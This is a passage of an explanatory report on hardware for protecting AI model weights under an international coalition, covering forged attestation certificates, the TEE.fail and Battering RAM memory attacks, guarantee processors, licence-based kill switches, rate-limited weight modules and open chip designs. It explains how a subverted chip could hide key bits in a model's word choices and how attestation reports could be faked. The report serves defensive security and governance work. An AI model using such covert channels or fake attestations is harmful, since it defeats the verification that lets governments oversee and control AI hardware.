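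The random numbers prevent anyone from replaying an old report. If the chip reports hashes accurately, the host country's staff can't swap in a program that copies the weights, because its hash would be different.

However, every government relies on the maker's certificate to know that the chip is real. Anyone who controlled the maker's signing key could certify a private key stored on an ordinary computer. That computer could then pass as a protected chip, report the approved hashes and receive all six partial results, so the supplier state would not have to alter any chips.

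This is much easier than subverting five other members' key modules. With a false certificate, the supplier state only has to divert one properly approved decryption to its own computer. The members' modules could all be sound, and their records would show a normal vote.

Members could reduce this risk by requiring more than one certificate. For example, each government could send inspectors to the factory to examine chips and record their public keys, then release secrets only to those chips. The maker could then no longer fake a chip, but it could still keep copies of real chips' private keys.

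### Attacks on server memory in 2025

In autumn 2025, several academic teams showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could defeat these protections without the maker's help. The Battering RAM attack used a device costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory. That October, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, which attacked recent Intel and AMD servers with less than $1,000 worth of equipment.

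TEE.fail exploits a shortcut in how the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result, because adding fresh randomness to every write would slow memory access and take up storage. An attacker can therefore recover a secret without breaking the cipher. Suppose the attacker learns that a 0 at a certain address always appears as 5C and a 1 as E9. If the program later writes a secret there one bit at a time, and the attacker sees E9, 5C, 5C, E9, the secret begins 1 0 0 1.

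The researchers used this kind of comparison to learn the one-time number behind a signature. They could then calculate the main processor's attestation key, just as Roche had calculated keys from Infineon's chips, and use it to sign false reports about what a server was running. With these reports, they made a task appear to be running under Nvidia's protection when it was not, even though they hadn't broken into Nvidia's chips.

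Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attackers who can connect equipment to the memory. Nvidia recommended physical security to reduce the risk. These answers are reasonable for a company that rents computers from a large cloud provider and mainly worries about hackers and dishonest customers. They don't help a coalition that worries about the country hosting its data centre, because that country's government can enter the building.

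### A guard between the chip and the world

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), proposes hardware for states that distrust each other. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the report. The design puts one or more AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller chip called the guarantee processor. All data going in or out passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt it, sign statements about what the AI chips have done, and optionally enforce rules.

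The enclosure would also contain the memory, so an attacker would have to break in before connecting a device to the memory. A sensor would detect the intrusion and wipe the secrets on both chips, including the private key that signs the statements. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The sensor would work separately from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

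The design would be open source, and all parties could audit it. Petrie and colleagues add that the parties would need to secure and monitor the supply chain to their own satisfaction. They also describe how the guarantee processor could encrypt a model's weights before they leave the enclosure and allow only particular devices in other countries to decrypt them. A state could then run another state's model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the developer could not revoke access.

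Petrie and colleagues suggest that a quorum of states could set the rules. They also suggest that devices could stop working unless they receive a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. This would keep security fixes current but also create a slow kill switch. If each update needed signatures from six of nine members, any four could shut down all the chips within three months by refusing to sign. The members would at least know about this power in advance, and no single state would have it.

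Another proposal by Petrie makes the switch even more explicit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes it as spreading about 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use less than 1 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Each block would check for a valid licence before letting part of the chip work. This would make the switch hard to bypass, but whoever holds the licensing key could stop the chip by withholding a licence.

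### What a subverted AI chip could still leak

The guarantee processor would play the same role for an AI chip as Desmedt's warden plays for a signing device. The AI chip would still be too complicated for the members to inspect, but it could communicate only through a simpler chip that they could check. It could then leak secrets only by hiding them in the model's answers.

A language model usually chooses each word at random from several likely ones. A subverted chip could leak data through these choices by discarding words until one carried the right bit, as a subverted key module could do with signatures. The answers would still read normally, and an agent of the supplier state could collect the bits by using the model like any other customer.

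At one bit per word, a 256-bit key would leak in 256 words, which is less than a page. The weights would take much longer. A 5.6-terabyte file contains about 45 trillion bits, so leaking all of it would take more than 140 years even at 10,000 words a second. The key should therefore never enter the AI chip. The guarantee processor can decrypt the weights and pass only the weights on, so that the AI chip never has a key to leak.

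The guarantee processor could also supply the random numbers used to choose the words in each answer. Members could then repeat some answers on a different maker's chips and look for differences. The test would be imperfect because different chips round their calculations differently, and small differences can change a word.

### A sealed module for model weights

The secure weight module is proposed tamper-resistant hardware that would hold AI model weights and prevent their extraction, whereas an HSM only has to hold keys. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranked areas of AI security with the help of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, placing confidential computing fourth in importance and the module eighth. Gekker and colleagues call the module "tamper-proof" in the priority's name but "tamper-resistant" in its description,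 which is a more realistic goal.

Such a module has an advantage over an HSM because model weights are so large that a limit on output speed can make them very slow to steal. Over a 100-gigabit network connection, a thief could copy a 5.6-terabyte file of weights in under eight minutes. With a limit of about 60,000 bytes a second, copying it would take about three years, but the module could still send about 10,000 English words a second. A simple circuit could enforce the limit and would be much easier for inspectors to check than an AI processor.

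The limit would not protect a key, since 32 bytes would pass through in about half a millisecond. It would also work better for a model answering questions than for one in training, because training spreads the work over many processors that constantly exchange large amounts of data. For training, the members would have to put the whole system behind the limit.

Size is a practical obstacle even if the hardware only runs models and never trains them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a 5.6-terabyte model would take 70 of them. Each can use up to 700 watts, so together they could produce up to 49 kilowatts of heat. Newer chips hold more, but a module for the largest models would still have to be something like a sealed rack, with cooling pipes or ducts through which an attacker might get in. Technicians could not replace a broken part without opening the seal.

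The alternative is to seal small groups of chips separately and encrypt the connections between them. Petrie and colleagues noted in April 2025 that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet work across several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this.

A coalition would probably have to pay for much of this itself. Most AI companies want protection against thieves and can trust their own suppliers, so they have little reason to pay for hardware that rival governments can audit. The sixth item on Gekker and colleagues' list is partnerships between governments and AI companies to fund security that no single organisation could achieve alone.

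### OpenTitan and the factory

Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend building the guarantee processor from an open security design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Google and several partners launched OpenTitan in 2019 as a public design for a small chip that checks a computer's software at startup and protects its keys. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton began producing the chips in early 2025. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, a similar design for a circuit that chipmakers build into their own larger processors.

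OpenTitan shows that companies can develop a commercial security chip in public, with code that any government can examine. But it is much too slow to serve as a guarantee processor. It runs at about 100 million cycles a second, so even at one byte per cycle, it would need more than 15 hours to load a 5.6-terabyte model. A guarantee processor would need much faster encryption circuits, which someone would have to design and the members would also have to audit.

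An open design also does not prove that the factory built the chip as designed. The public code describes the chip's logic, which engineers must turn into a physical layout using standard cells that the factory usually keeps confidential. Governments would need the layout files to compare a chip with its design under a microscope. Some analogue parts of OpenTitan also come from the manufacturer and are not in the public code. These include the source of physical noise for its random number generator, which would be the most useful part for a factory to alter if it wanted to make keys predictable. Reproducible builds cannot solve this problem, because they rely on comparing hashes of software, and a physical circuit cannot be hashed.

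An open design also lets several companies make the same chip. A coalition could order OpenTitan chips from factories in different countries and split each secret among the chips, as Myst does with smart cards. Any mistakes in the design would be in every chip, but every member could look for them.

Caliptra offers less independence. When it is built into an Nvidia processor, Nvidia designs the rest of the chip and one factory makes all of it. Other circuits on the chip might be able to read Caliptra's secrets, even if its code were perfect.

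### How soon the hardware could be ready

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but they expect that early devices may have to be less secure and use simpler rules. They say work should ideally begin as soon as possible.

Ansari is more cautious, assessing 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and finding that those most needed for verifying treaties are also the least mature. Putting all the enforcement in one guarantee processor makes it easier to protect, but also creates a single point of failure. Nobody has yet published how much the processor would slow down the AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that measures and limits computation on a chip, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it. If the work had started when the paper appeared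 in April 2026, it would be finished between late 2031 and 2034.

Ansari warns that this may be too late, because such requirements are practical only while a few companies make the most advanced chips, and that period may be ending. A coalition that wanted protected chips only for its own data centres would not have to wait for worldwide deployment, but it would still need a chipmaker willing to build them.

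Ansari also argues that because no hardware can be completely tamper-proof, governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. This works for an agreement to limit training, since the other states can respond when they find a broken seal, but it protects weights less well because a thief may have copied them before an inspector finds the damage.
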